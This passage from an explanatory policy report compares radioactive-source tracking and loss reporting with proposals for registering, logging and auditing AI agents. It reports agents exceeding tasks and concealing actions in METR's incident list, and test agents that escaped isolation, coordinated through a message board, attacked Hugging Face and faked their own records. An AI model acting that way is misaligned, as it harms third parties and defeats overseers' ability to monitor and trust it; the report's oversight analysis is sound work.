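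Anonymous proofs seem sensible for agents that only read public pages, and traceable identifiers for agents that buy, publish or change things. Chan and colleagues also thought identifiers were most justified where an AI system makes payments or contacts people. The price researcher could then stay anonymous, while an agent like MJ Rathbun would need a traceable identifier before it could post on GitHub. It would sometimes be hard to decide which kind an agent needs, since an agent can do harm just by reading, for instance by collecting personal details from thousands of pages.

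### Refusing unsigned requests

Signing has to benefit the agent, because a website can't force anyone to sign. Chowdhury proposes a file in which a site sets different terms for different pages. A newspaper could leave its ordinary articles open to everyone but require a signature for subscriber-only pages. A subscriber's agent would also carry a token showing that it was acting for a subscriber, without naming the subscriber. In Chowdhury's test, the whole exchange added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds of processing per request. At 1,000 requests a second, this would use at most about two thirds of one processor, so the extra load is unlikely to stop a large site.

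Identifying itself can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare's default settings for websites joining its network from 15 September 2026 block AI agents and training crawlers on pages with advertising. An agent that identifies itself honestly may therefore see only the front page, while one that passes for Chrome can read the whole site unless Cloudflare detects it another way. Operators will have little reason to sign if sites use signatures mainly to decide which agents to block.

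A site could remove the advantage of hiding by refusing every unsigned request, but that would also shut out people, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, including whether it is a person or a machine. A site operator therefore can't infer from an unsigned request that something is wrong, as a harbour master can when a large ship appears on radar without sending an AIS signal.

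Refusing unsigned requests works better where people have no reason to go, such as an interface built only for software. A bank could accept payment instructions from agents only through such an interface and require a signature on each one. A dishonest operator could still send an agent to the bank's ordinary website with a customer's password. The bank would then have to recognise the agent from its behaviour, just as it would without signatures.

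## Recording transfers and activity, and checking the records

An identifier leads to the right person only if somebody updates the records when an item changes hands. For the strongest American sources, the licensees have to do this themselves. They must report five kinds of event to the NSTS, each by the close of the next business day:

| Event | Who reports it | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
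| Manufacture | The manufacturer | Date and initial activity |
| Transfer | The sender | Recipient, shipping date, expected arrival date |
| Receipt | The recipient | Sender, date of arrival |
| Disassembly | The licensee that takes the source apart | Date |
| Disposal | The licensee that disposes of the source | Waste manifest and container numbers, date, method |

Licensees send about two thirds of their reports through the NSTS website. They can also upload a file or send NRC Form 748 by email, fax or post, and in an emergency they can phone a help desk and send the paperwork afterwards. A licensee that discovers a mistake or a missed report has five business days to correct it.

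The supplier and the buyer each report a transfer. Suppose a supplier ships a source on Monday and expects it to arrive on Wednesday. The supplier must report the shipment by the end of Tuesday, and the buyer must report the receipt by the end of Thursday. If the buyer doesn't report it, the NSTS alerts the regulators. If a thief took the source from the truck on Monday night, that alert might not come until late in the week, though a buyer waiting for a delivery would probably phone the supplier sooner.

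The reporting takes little work. The NRC's *Information Collection* (2026), a notice published in the Federal Register in April, estimates that 977 licensees send 17,825 reports a year and spend 2,181 hours on them, or a little over two hours per licensee. The true number of reports may be nearer 15,000, because the NRC's supporting statement for the form includes 3,279 file uploads in the total but elsewhere estimates about 480. The NSTS holds records for about 1,400 licensees, and the other 400 or so probably have nothing to report in a typical year, like a hospital that keeps the same source for a decade. The supporting statement puts the cost of running the system at about $3.4 million a year.

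Under these rules, licensees report changes in who possesses a source, but mostly not changes in where it is, so a radiography firm that takes a source to a pipeline for three weeks usually reports nothing. But if it sends the source back to the manufacturer for an afternoon's maintenance, both companies have to report it. The NRC encourages licensees to update the address when they move a source for a long time, but doesn't require it.

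That is encouraging for anyone designing a register of agents, since an agent's location is hard even to define. A register modeled on the NSTS would need a report when a business sold an agent to another firm or gave it to a new operator, but not when a hosting company moved it to another machine.

### The yearly balance

Once a year, every licensee has to compare its stock with its NSTS records. Suppose a firm starts the year with 12 sources, receives 5, transfers 4 and disposes of 2. It should then have

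12 + 5 − 4 − 2 = 11.

If its staff can find only 10, either a source is missing or somebody forgot to report that one had left. They can identify the source by comparing the serial numbers on the capsules with those in the NSTS.

Checking serial numbers also catches errors that comparing totals would miss. If a new source arrived without a report and an old one vanished, the staff would still count 11, but each list would contain a serial number that the other lacked. The totals can also differ when nothing is wrong. For example, an iridium source drops off the active list when it decays below the tracking threshold, even though the capsule is still in the storeroom.

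The yearly comparison needs a starting figure, so the 2006 rule that created the reporting duties required each licensee to submit an initial inventory, according to the Federal Register. Inspectors check that licensees make the comparison. But a year is a long time for a dangerous source to be missing, so the comparison works best as a backup to more frequent checks, such as the weekly one that the NRC now proposes to drop for Category 2 material.

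All of this works because radioactive sources can't copy themselves. A licensee can get a new capsule only by making it or receiving it from someone else, and a transfer that adds a capsule to one licensee's stock removes it from another's.

### The same sum for agents

Suppose an operator has 12 agent instances running and starts 5 more. Four finish their tasks and the operator shuts down 2 others, so 11 should remain. If a count finds 14, some of the agents may have started helpers. If it finds 10, one may have finished early. Even if it finds 11, an intruder may be running a stolen copy on a machine that the operator can't see.

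*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent could create sub-agents to help it, either by calling copies of itself over the internet or by programming a new agent for part of a job. Each sub-agent can malfunction or be attacked, and stopping the original agent may not stop the others. Chan and colleagues wrote that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

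Giving every instance an identifier helps if the software that starts a sub-agent also registers it. The operator can then compare lists, as the radiography firm does. But an agent, unlike a capsule, can be copied, and the copy may carry the original's identifier. An unregistered sub-agent has no identifier at all. Counting things that an agent can't create for itself seems more promising.

One option is to count credentials. If only the issuer can create valid ones, it can do the NSTS sum exactly. For example, if it starts with 12 valid credentials, issues 5, lets 4 expire and cancels 2, then 11 should remain valid. But several copies of an agent can share one credential, so the sum gives the number of credentials, not the number of agents using them. The issuer might notice somebody using the same credential in two places at once.

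Computing time is harder to share without leaving a trace, because somebody has to pay for it. If 11 agents normally use about 2 million tokens each per day, the operator expects a daily bill for about 22 million. A bill for 30 million could mean that four extra agents were running, or that the 11 had harder tasks that day. The operator has a reason to investigate but no serial number to look for. A thief who runs a stolen copy on their own account adds nothing to the operator's bill, and running a model on a home computer adds only to the electricity bill.

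The best substitute is probably a list of actions kept by the services that the agents use. Suppose the operator's log lists 40 payments and the bank's lists 43. Each extra payment has a transaction number, a time and a recipient, so the operator knows which ones to investigate, even without knowing how many agents were running. Two parties have recorded the same events separately, as they do when a source changes hands. The comparison can miss an action if the service keeps no useful record of it. If all the agents share one account, the bank also can't tell which of them made a payment.

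An operator looking for unauthorised activity would therefore do better to account for each action than for each agent. This requires records of what each agent did and on whose instructions.

### Activity logs and delegation chains

An activity log is a record of what an agent received, decided and did. Many programs for building agents already keep one. Chan and colleagues propose that both the company running an agent as a service and the companies whose tools it uses should keep logs. The company running the agent can see how a tool's output changed the agent's later behaviour, while the tool's provider can see what many agents did with the tool.

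The amount of detail recorded could depend on how dangerous the agent is. A regulator might require a full record for an agent that trades on financial markets and only a summary for one that sorts holiday photographs. Operators might also have to keep logs after an agent is shut down, because they can start a new agent with the old one's memory and continue the same work. An investigator would then have to combine the two logs.

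Chan and colleagues focus on agents that companies run for their users, because those companies can already see all of the agents' inputs and outputs. When an operator downloads a model and runs it at home, no company can see them. When an operator combines models from several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done, each company has only part of the record.

The records also have to link to one another. When one agent hands part of a job to another, the record of who asked whom to do what is called a delegation chain. An agent's job can easily involve three companies, but *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) states that existing ways of granting access assume a single organisation and only a few steps of delegation.

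Engineers have proposed several ways to record these chains. At a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group meeting in April 2026, the company Vouched demonstrated MCPI, a framework in which agents carry credentials showing what someone has delegated to them and the software generates an audit trail, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). A more general plan, AUDIT, is before the Internet Engineering Task Force.

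### The AUDIT proposal

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveller wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

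Under AUDIT, each participant would record its own part. If the traveller had set a limit of $300, the records might look like this:

| Type of record | Who makes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The traveller's app | Request for a cheap flight, at most $300 |
| Delegation | The traveller's agent | The agency's agent may book, up to $300 |
| Delegation | The agency's agent | The airline's agent may book, with no limit |
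| Action | The airline's booking system | Business-class ticket sold for $1,900 |

All the records carry the same trace identifier, and each refers to the event before it. An auditor can start from the ticket and work backwards until they find a record that includes the limit. In this case the limit disappeared when the agency's agent handed the job on, so the agency probably owes the refund.

AUDIT also has a record type for changes in permission. If the traveller had approved the $1,900 fare on their phone, that record would show it, and the agency would have a good defence. A conventional log might show only that the airline sold a ticket.

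Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should have to trust the agent's account of itself. A party independent of the agent should normally store the records, and the services the agent uses should record the requests they receive. For important actions, AUDIT can add evidence about which software was running. It can also register the record in a log that allows additions but no deletions, so nobody can later deny that the record existed.

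The proposal acknowledges that these safeguards have limits. The chain will lack its final record if the airline refuses to record what it sold, and the companies can agree on a false account if they all collude. AUDIT is also designed for working out afterwards what happened, and it leaves open whether the same records could help to stop an agent during a job.

AUDIT is still a long way from being a standard. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group, the usual step before engineers develop a standard together. The IETF declined on 6 July, according to the request's document history. It had approved meetings on how agents communicate and how to discover them, according to its *BOF Requests*, so the subject of agents was not the problem.

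A refusal need not be final either. The same list shows that the IETF declined a request from January about secure collaboration between agents and approved a new version in June. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised AUDIT draft on 7 September, replacing one due to expire on 19 November. The revision is valid until 11 March 2027, but it is an individual draft, which doesn't need the IETF's endorsement to be published.

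### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in September would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal standards agency, to publish standards for organisations that use agents within a year of the bill becoming law. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), these would cover a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do.

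Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), adds that the inventory should include every agent operating on an organisation's systems, whether management bought it, an employee started it, or it arrived inside another company's software. The organisation should also verify who built and who operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

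This is more like the radiography firm's count of its own storeroom than like the NSTS. Each organisation would keep its own list, and neither description of the bill says it would have to send the list to a regulator or report when an agent passes to another firm. The inventory might reveal an unknown agent on a company's network, but it wouldn't help a stranger whose files that agent had deleted.

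The term "tamper-proof" is also slightly too strong. Software can make tampering obvious by including in each log entry a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, so anyone who alters or deletes an old entry breaks the sequence. But if an agent acts without making an entry, the sequence stays intact, and only a separate record, such as the bank's list of payments, would reveal the omission.

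The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal agencies and their contractors to follow them. Experience with the NSTS suggests that voluntary record-keeping may not achieve much. The NRC built the system with 97 optional fields for details such as package numbers, and it reports that no licensee has ever used them. Companies have a stronger motive to track their agents, because a stray agent can damage their own systems, but they have less reason to keep records that mainly help outsiders.

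The supporters include Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy, which sell network security or domain names and could gain customers from the standards. The standards could still be a good idea, but NIST would need to avoid writing them around particular products. The bill faces the same January deadline as the others. Even if it became law in December 2026, NIST would have until December 2027 to publish the standards.

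### Whether anybody checks the logs

The best evidence that ordinary logs are useful comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In June 2026, its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

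No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied".

This is good news about the incidents on the list, but it is weak evidence about any others. People can only list incidents they know about, so an incident in which an agent successfully erased its traces would be missing. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

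The sample is also uneven. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the remaining 2 anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large because it publishes more, rather than because its agents misbehave more often. The June list predates OpenAI's disclosure in July that its test agents had attacked Hugging Face.

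The words "if applied" matter as much as the 44 cases, because even specialists don't always apply such monitoring. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an evaluation by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, in which some agents went beyond their instructions. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and had misconfigured some of their prompts. It had no purpose-built system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. A log could still show what the agents had done, but not in time to stop them.

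### Storage and privacy

Storing text is cheap. An agent that writes 1.6 billion tokens in a year produces roughly 6 gigabytes of text, at four bytes per token. If it reads ten times as much as it writes, a complete log takes about 70 gigabytes, which would cost $1.40 a month to keep at two cents per gigabyte a month. Storing screenshots costs more. A browser agent that saved a half-megabyte screenshot every five seconds would fill about 3 terabytes in a year, which would cost around $63 a month at the same price.

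Reading the log takes the most work. The agent's own output would come to about 1.2 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 40 years to finish it. Software therefore has to do most of the checking and choose the few passages a person should see.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. An NSTS report names the employee who prepared it but contains hardly any other personal information, and it doesn't show which patients a hospital treated with the source. An agent's log may contain a user's symptoms, a letter to their employer and their bank password. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over enough of what people do, information about the agents will amount to information about their users. A government could find it easier to watch people through a few large companies than directly.

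Business customers already pay attention to this. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies offered language models with no logging, although Google's version kept records for 72 hours. A company can also monitor an agent without storing what it sees, just as a messaging service can block an abusive message without keeping a copy. That protects the user, but a victim who discovers the damage on the fourth day may find the evidence gone.

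AUDIT would reduce the exposure by registering only a hash of a conversation, while the text stayed with whoever already had it. In a dispute, that party could produce the text and the auditor could check that nobody had changed it. Registering the hash would still reveal that an interaction took place at a certain time. The trace identifier that lets an auditor follow the flight booking across three companies could also let those companies follow the traveller. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to connect them.

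It is also hard to decide how long to keep the logs. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff over a long period, whose bias might show only when somebody compares its decisions across many companies. Deleting its logs after a month would protect the applicants' personal details but also destroy the evidence that it had treated them unfairly. An operator could compromise by keeping records of delegations, permission changes and final decisions for years, and conversations for only a few weeks. A rejected applicant who complained a year later could then find out which agent had made the decision and who was responsible for it, but probably not why it had turned them down.

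## Reporting a loss or theft

Logs and yearly counts can show a licensee that a source is missing, but nobody else can look for it, or keep away from it, until the licensee tells them. American law therefore sets deadlines for phoning the authorities:

| What has happened | Whom to call | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals or tries to steal Category 1 or 2 material | Local police, then the NRC | Police immediately, the NRC within 4 hours of discovery |
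| A Category 1 shipment is missing | Local police and the NRC | 1 hour |
| A Category 2 shipment is missing | The NRC | 4 hours, and again if it is still missing after 24 hours |
| Any material above a set quantity is missing and could expose the public | The NRC | Immediately |
| A smaller quantity is still missing | The NRC | 30 days |

The rule on intruders is in the NRC's *§ 37.57 Reporting of events*, and the rules on shipments are in eCFR's *§ 37.81 Reporting of events*. The last two rows come from eCFR's *§ 20.2201 Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, which covers far more sources than the NSTS does. For caesium-137, a licensee must call immediately if the missing source holds at least 0.00037 TBq. The capsule lost in Western Australia held about 50 times that amount, so an American licensee who lost a similar one would have to call immediately, even though the NSTS would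 have no record of it.

All these deadlines start when the licensee discovers the loss, not when the loss occurs. A firm that checks its storeroom once a year can therefore report a source eleven months after it vanished and still be on time. Nobody was checking at the Goiânia clinic, so the deadline would never have started.

The licensee must file a written report within 30 days of the call. The report describes the material, how it disappeared, where it probably is, who may have received a dose, and what the licensee is doing to recover it and prevent another loss. The names of exposed people go on a separate, detachable part. If the licensee later learns anything important, it has 30 days to report that too.

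The NRC can also fine a licensee that loses a source. The law allows fines of more than $300,000 per violation per day, but fines for a lost source are usually far smaller. The NRC bases them partly on the cost of lawful disposal, so that dumping a source doesn't save money. It can reduce or drop a fine if the licensee found the problem itself and fixed it promptly. Deliberate violations can lead to prosecution.

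### The international database

A stolen source can cross a border, so governments share reports through the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), a record of cases in which radioactive material left regulatory control. Licensees report to their national regulator, and the government decides whether to tell the IAEA, since reporting to the ITDB is voluntary (IAEA, 2025). A state that wants to take part applies through official channels such as its foreign ministry. The 145 participating states can read everything, and the public sees only summaries. NEI Magazine notes that INTERPOL, the World Customs Organisation and the UN's drugs and crime office have limited access.

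The summary from March 2026 lists 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025. The IAEA considers a link to trafficking or malicious use confirmed or likely in 359 of them and unlikely in 3,147, and can't tell in the other 1,120. Thefts and attempted thefts make up 730 of the incidents, and almost 55% of those, or about 400, happened during transport. Nobody has recovered the material in more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240. If the 400 include failed attempts, in which there was nothing to recover, the unrecovered share of completed thefts must be higher.

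These figures are minimums, and undercounting can distort the percentages as well as the totals. A driver notices an empty truck the same day, but nobody may notice for months that an unused source has been stolen from a storeroom. Suppose states reported every theft in transit but only half of the others. The true numbers would then be 400 in transit and 660 elsewhere, and transport's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Transport would still be a serious problem, but a government that relied on the published share might spend too little on guarding storerooms.

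Trends are even less reliable. Reported incidents rose 61%, from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to states catching up on old cases. Only 34 of the 145 states reported anything in 2025. An earlier jump, in 2006 and 2007, came from one state changing how it reported. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) also links the long-term trends to better detection and reporting. If governments set up a similar database for AI agents, reported incidents would probably climb steeply for the first few years, whether or not agents were behaving worse.

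### What to report when nothing is missing

Since a thief who copies an agent or a model leaves the original in place, a duty to report "missing" agents would hardly ever apply. The trigger has to be evidence that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, or that somebody else has gained control of something. At least four different events could qualify:

| Event | What the holder might notice | Who needs to know first |
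|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its permitted environment | Traffic to systems it should not reach | The owners of those systems |
| An outsider takes over an agent | Actions that match none of the operator's instructions | Services where the agent has accounts |
| Someone copies a model's files | A large, unexplained transfer of data | The developer, then the government |
| A credential leaks | Use from an unfamiliar place | The issuer, which can cancel it |

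The events differ in how easy they are to detect and to undo. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte and takes more than two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A transfer that large may show up in network records. A credential can be short enough to photograph, at a few dozen characters. The issuer can cancel a leaked credential in seconds, so the best deadline for reporting one is a matter of minutes, and the report should go to the issuer, not a regulator. Nobody can cancel a copied model, but a government that learns of the theft can warn likely targets.

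A takeover is probably the hardest to notice. The agent keeps running on the operator's machine, under its usual identifier and with valid credentials, while following someone else's instructions. A bank that receives a strange payment request may notice first, so a reporting rule that applied only to operators would miss many takeovers.

A rule also has to leave out trivial cases. Agents often try things they shouldn't, particularly in tests, and a regulator that received a report of every blocked attempt would soon stop reading the reports. Under American rules, a licensee that loses radioactive material must phone immediately if the loss could expose people outside the areas it controls, and has 30 days to report smaller amounts. A company that runs agents could likewise report at once if an agent might have reached somebody else's system, and send a periodic summary of the incidents that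 stayed inside its own network.

Suspicion of theft could also require a report. A licensee that sees signs of a planned theft must assess them and tell the police where appropriate, and FindLaw's *§ 10.37.57 Reporting of events* requires it to notify the NRC within four hours of telling the police. Reporting suspicions matters more for agents, because an operator may never get proof that somebody copied a file.

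### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of these triggers so far, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside reviewers have all published accounts of it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

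The accounts give different starting dates because they cover different events. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems. But agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission.

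Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected it. By then, Hugging Face had told law enforcement but didn't know which model was behind the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Agents were attacking OpenAI itself, and at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

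In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is accurate about the alert on 19 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. A day later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out that the public still didn't know exactly when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. OpenAI answered that in its technical report in August.

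So Hugging Face didn't learn whose agents they were until about a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's staff told Hugging Face the same day they made the connection. Most of the delay came before that, while different people at OpenAI each had only part of the evidence.

### When the clock should have started

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. The table shows when a report to an outside body would have been due after each of them, under a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one:

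| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system | 8 July | 20 July |
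| 19 July | The alert that led to Hugging Face | 22 July | 3 August |

When the clock starts matters more here than how long the deadline is. A report made within 72 hours of 27 June would have arrived eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the clock had started on 19 July, even a report made within an hour would have come too late to prevent anything.

An early report might not have prevented the attack either. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the activity and advised that the test could continue, and a regulator with less information might have agreed. But to write the report, somebody would have had to decide whether agents with forbidden internet access counted as a loss of control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board, although another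 team had seen an agent using it in May.

The rule for radioactive material has a similar weakness. The reporting period starts when a loss "becomes known to the licensee". That moment is easy to identify when one safety officer is responsible for a storeroom, but much harder in a company where one team sees the message board and another handles security. A law for agents could start the period when any employee or automated monitor detects a listed event. OpenAI is now developing an internal version, with triggers that include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and breaches of other companies' security. These would alert the right people inside OpenAI, but not necessarily anyone outside.

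OpenAI did quickly report a flaw that the agents had exploited, telling the maker of the compromised software on 6 July. Software companies have reported flaws to each other for decades, but there is no equally established practice for reporting stray agents.

If OpenAI had reported the 5 July incident to a shared database and Hugging Face had reported its intrusion there a week or so later, someone who could read both reports might have noticed the OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence. The ITDB allows this kind of match for radioactive material, but only if one state reports the theft and the other reports finding the source, for example in a scrapyard.

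### What outside reviewers could see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. With a great deal of help from AI, they read about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, along with the contents of the main message board. OpenAI had first given them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected, but supplied a far more complete set after they pointed out the limitations of the first.

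OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that set off the alert. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had handled the incident. The reviewers couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the reviewers were free to tell readers if it removed something important. They say it removed nothing important except where the report notes it.

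The evidence was imperfect. Agents had faked small parts of the record in at least 96 of the transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to alter it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed much, but can't rule it out.

Their report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did in the week of the attack. A regulator would probably care more about why nobody stopped the agents in May or June, but the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

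### Reporting laws for AI

Three laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents, though New York's is not yet in force:

| Law | In force | Main deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
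| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU law doesn't say how many days developers of general-purpose models have to report an incident, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does. It allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems.

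The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's files or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A Californian developer whose most powerful model has been stolen may therefore have nothing to report under SB 53 until somebody is hurt, whereas a radiographer has to report a missing source before it hurts anyone, because the report is meant to prevent injuries. New York's final text largely follows California's definitions. The European code is closer to the NRC's approach, because it treats the theft of a model's files as a serious breach in itself.

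The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It might still have qualified under SB 53's remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The category excludes tests designed to produce such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some agents faked parts of their own records, so there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the attack. A lawyer could also argue that faking a few test outputs does not show such a risk. In Europe, the five-day deadline for breaches looks like the best fit. But the EU law mostly concerns models that a company has put on the market, and the main model was an internal prototype, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a commercial product.

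None of these laws would apply to the anonymous operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun, because they place the duty to report on the developers of the largest models. A comparable rule for radioactive sources would require only the manufacturer to report a loss.

In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed a transparency bill that would set wider disclosure requirements for certain AI companies and have the FTC enforce them (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). It isn't law, and it faces the same January deadline as the other bills.

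### Reasons to stay silent

A company that reports a stray agent risks bad publicity, lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. Schneier asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the agents' attack on Hugging Face to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is imperfect, because Morris released his program on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack. But a company's lawyers would still consider the Morris case before advising the company to report a stray agent.

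Fines for failing to report can offset a company's incentive to stay silent if they are large enough. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, and if the company expected a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $100,000. A scandal could easily cost it more. New York's $3 million maximum for repeated violations doesn't change the calculation much.

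Fines also work only on people who know they have something to report. In the Hugging Face case, the main problem was that the right people at OpenAI didn't know. A higher fine for late reporting might even discourage a company from looking. The NRC's practice of going easier on licensees who find and correct their own mistakes is a sensible way to reduce that danger. California could do the same for a developer whose own monitoring catches an escaped agent.

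Less serious events may need a different system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about mistakes and near misses. A pilot who files one within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. Under a similar scheme for AI, the team that saw the message board could have reported it in May without exposing OpenAI to a fine. The scheme wouldn't have protected the company after the break-in in July, and it shouldn't, because Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it.

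OpenAI's openness after 20 July is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a company would behave if no victim had noticed. Hugging Face had already published its account and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky as well as wrong.

Outside investigators can make up for some of this, but those who depend on an invitation have to consider whether they'll be invited again. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't have this problem when it investigates a plane crash, because it can legally demand records and an airline can't refuse it access. A body with similar powers over AI companies could have started its investigation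 with the warnings in May.

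## Finding items that nobody reported missing

A duty to report lost sources helps only if the holder notices the loss and is willing to report it. Otherwise somebody else has to find the source. Radiation detectors at scrapyards, steelworks, ports and border crossings catch some lost sources. Regulators find others by searching places where old records suggest a source may remain. Occasionally the first sign is a patient with unexplained burns. In 1997 doctors in Georgia recognised radiation injuries in eleven soldiers at Lilo, a training centre near Tbilisi that the Soviet army had once used. A search of the site found about a dozen caesium sources, including one in a coat pocket.

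Steelworks have their own reason to install detectors. If a source is melted with scrap, cobalt mixes into the steel, while caesium evaporates and collects in the dust filters. In January 1984 a truck carrying steel bars set off a detector at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The steel contained cobalt-60 from the therapy machine that scrap workers in Ciudad Juárez had taken apart about six weeks earlier. The authorities did not know that the source was loose until the truck set off the detector.

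### How a gate detector works

A truck entering a scrapyard drives slowly between two pillars that detect gamma rays, the penetrating kind of radiation that caesium and cobalt sources emit. Each pillar contains a large slab of plastic that gives off a tiny flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it. A light sensor turns the flashes into electrical pulses, and a computer counts them.

The detector's count is never zero, because soil, concrete and outer space all produce some radiation. Suppose the count averages 1,000 pulses a second when the gate is empty. It varies randomly, typically by about the square root of 1,000, or 32. If the yard sets the alarm at five times that variation above the average, or about 1,160 pulses, chance alone triggers it roughly once every three weeks. The truck's steel blocks some of the radiation from the ground. If the count drops to 900 as the truck drives in,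 a source has to add 260 pulses a second to set off the alarm, instead of 160.

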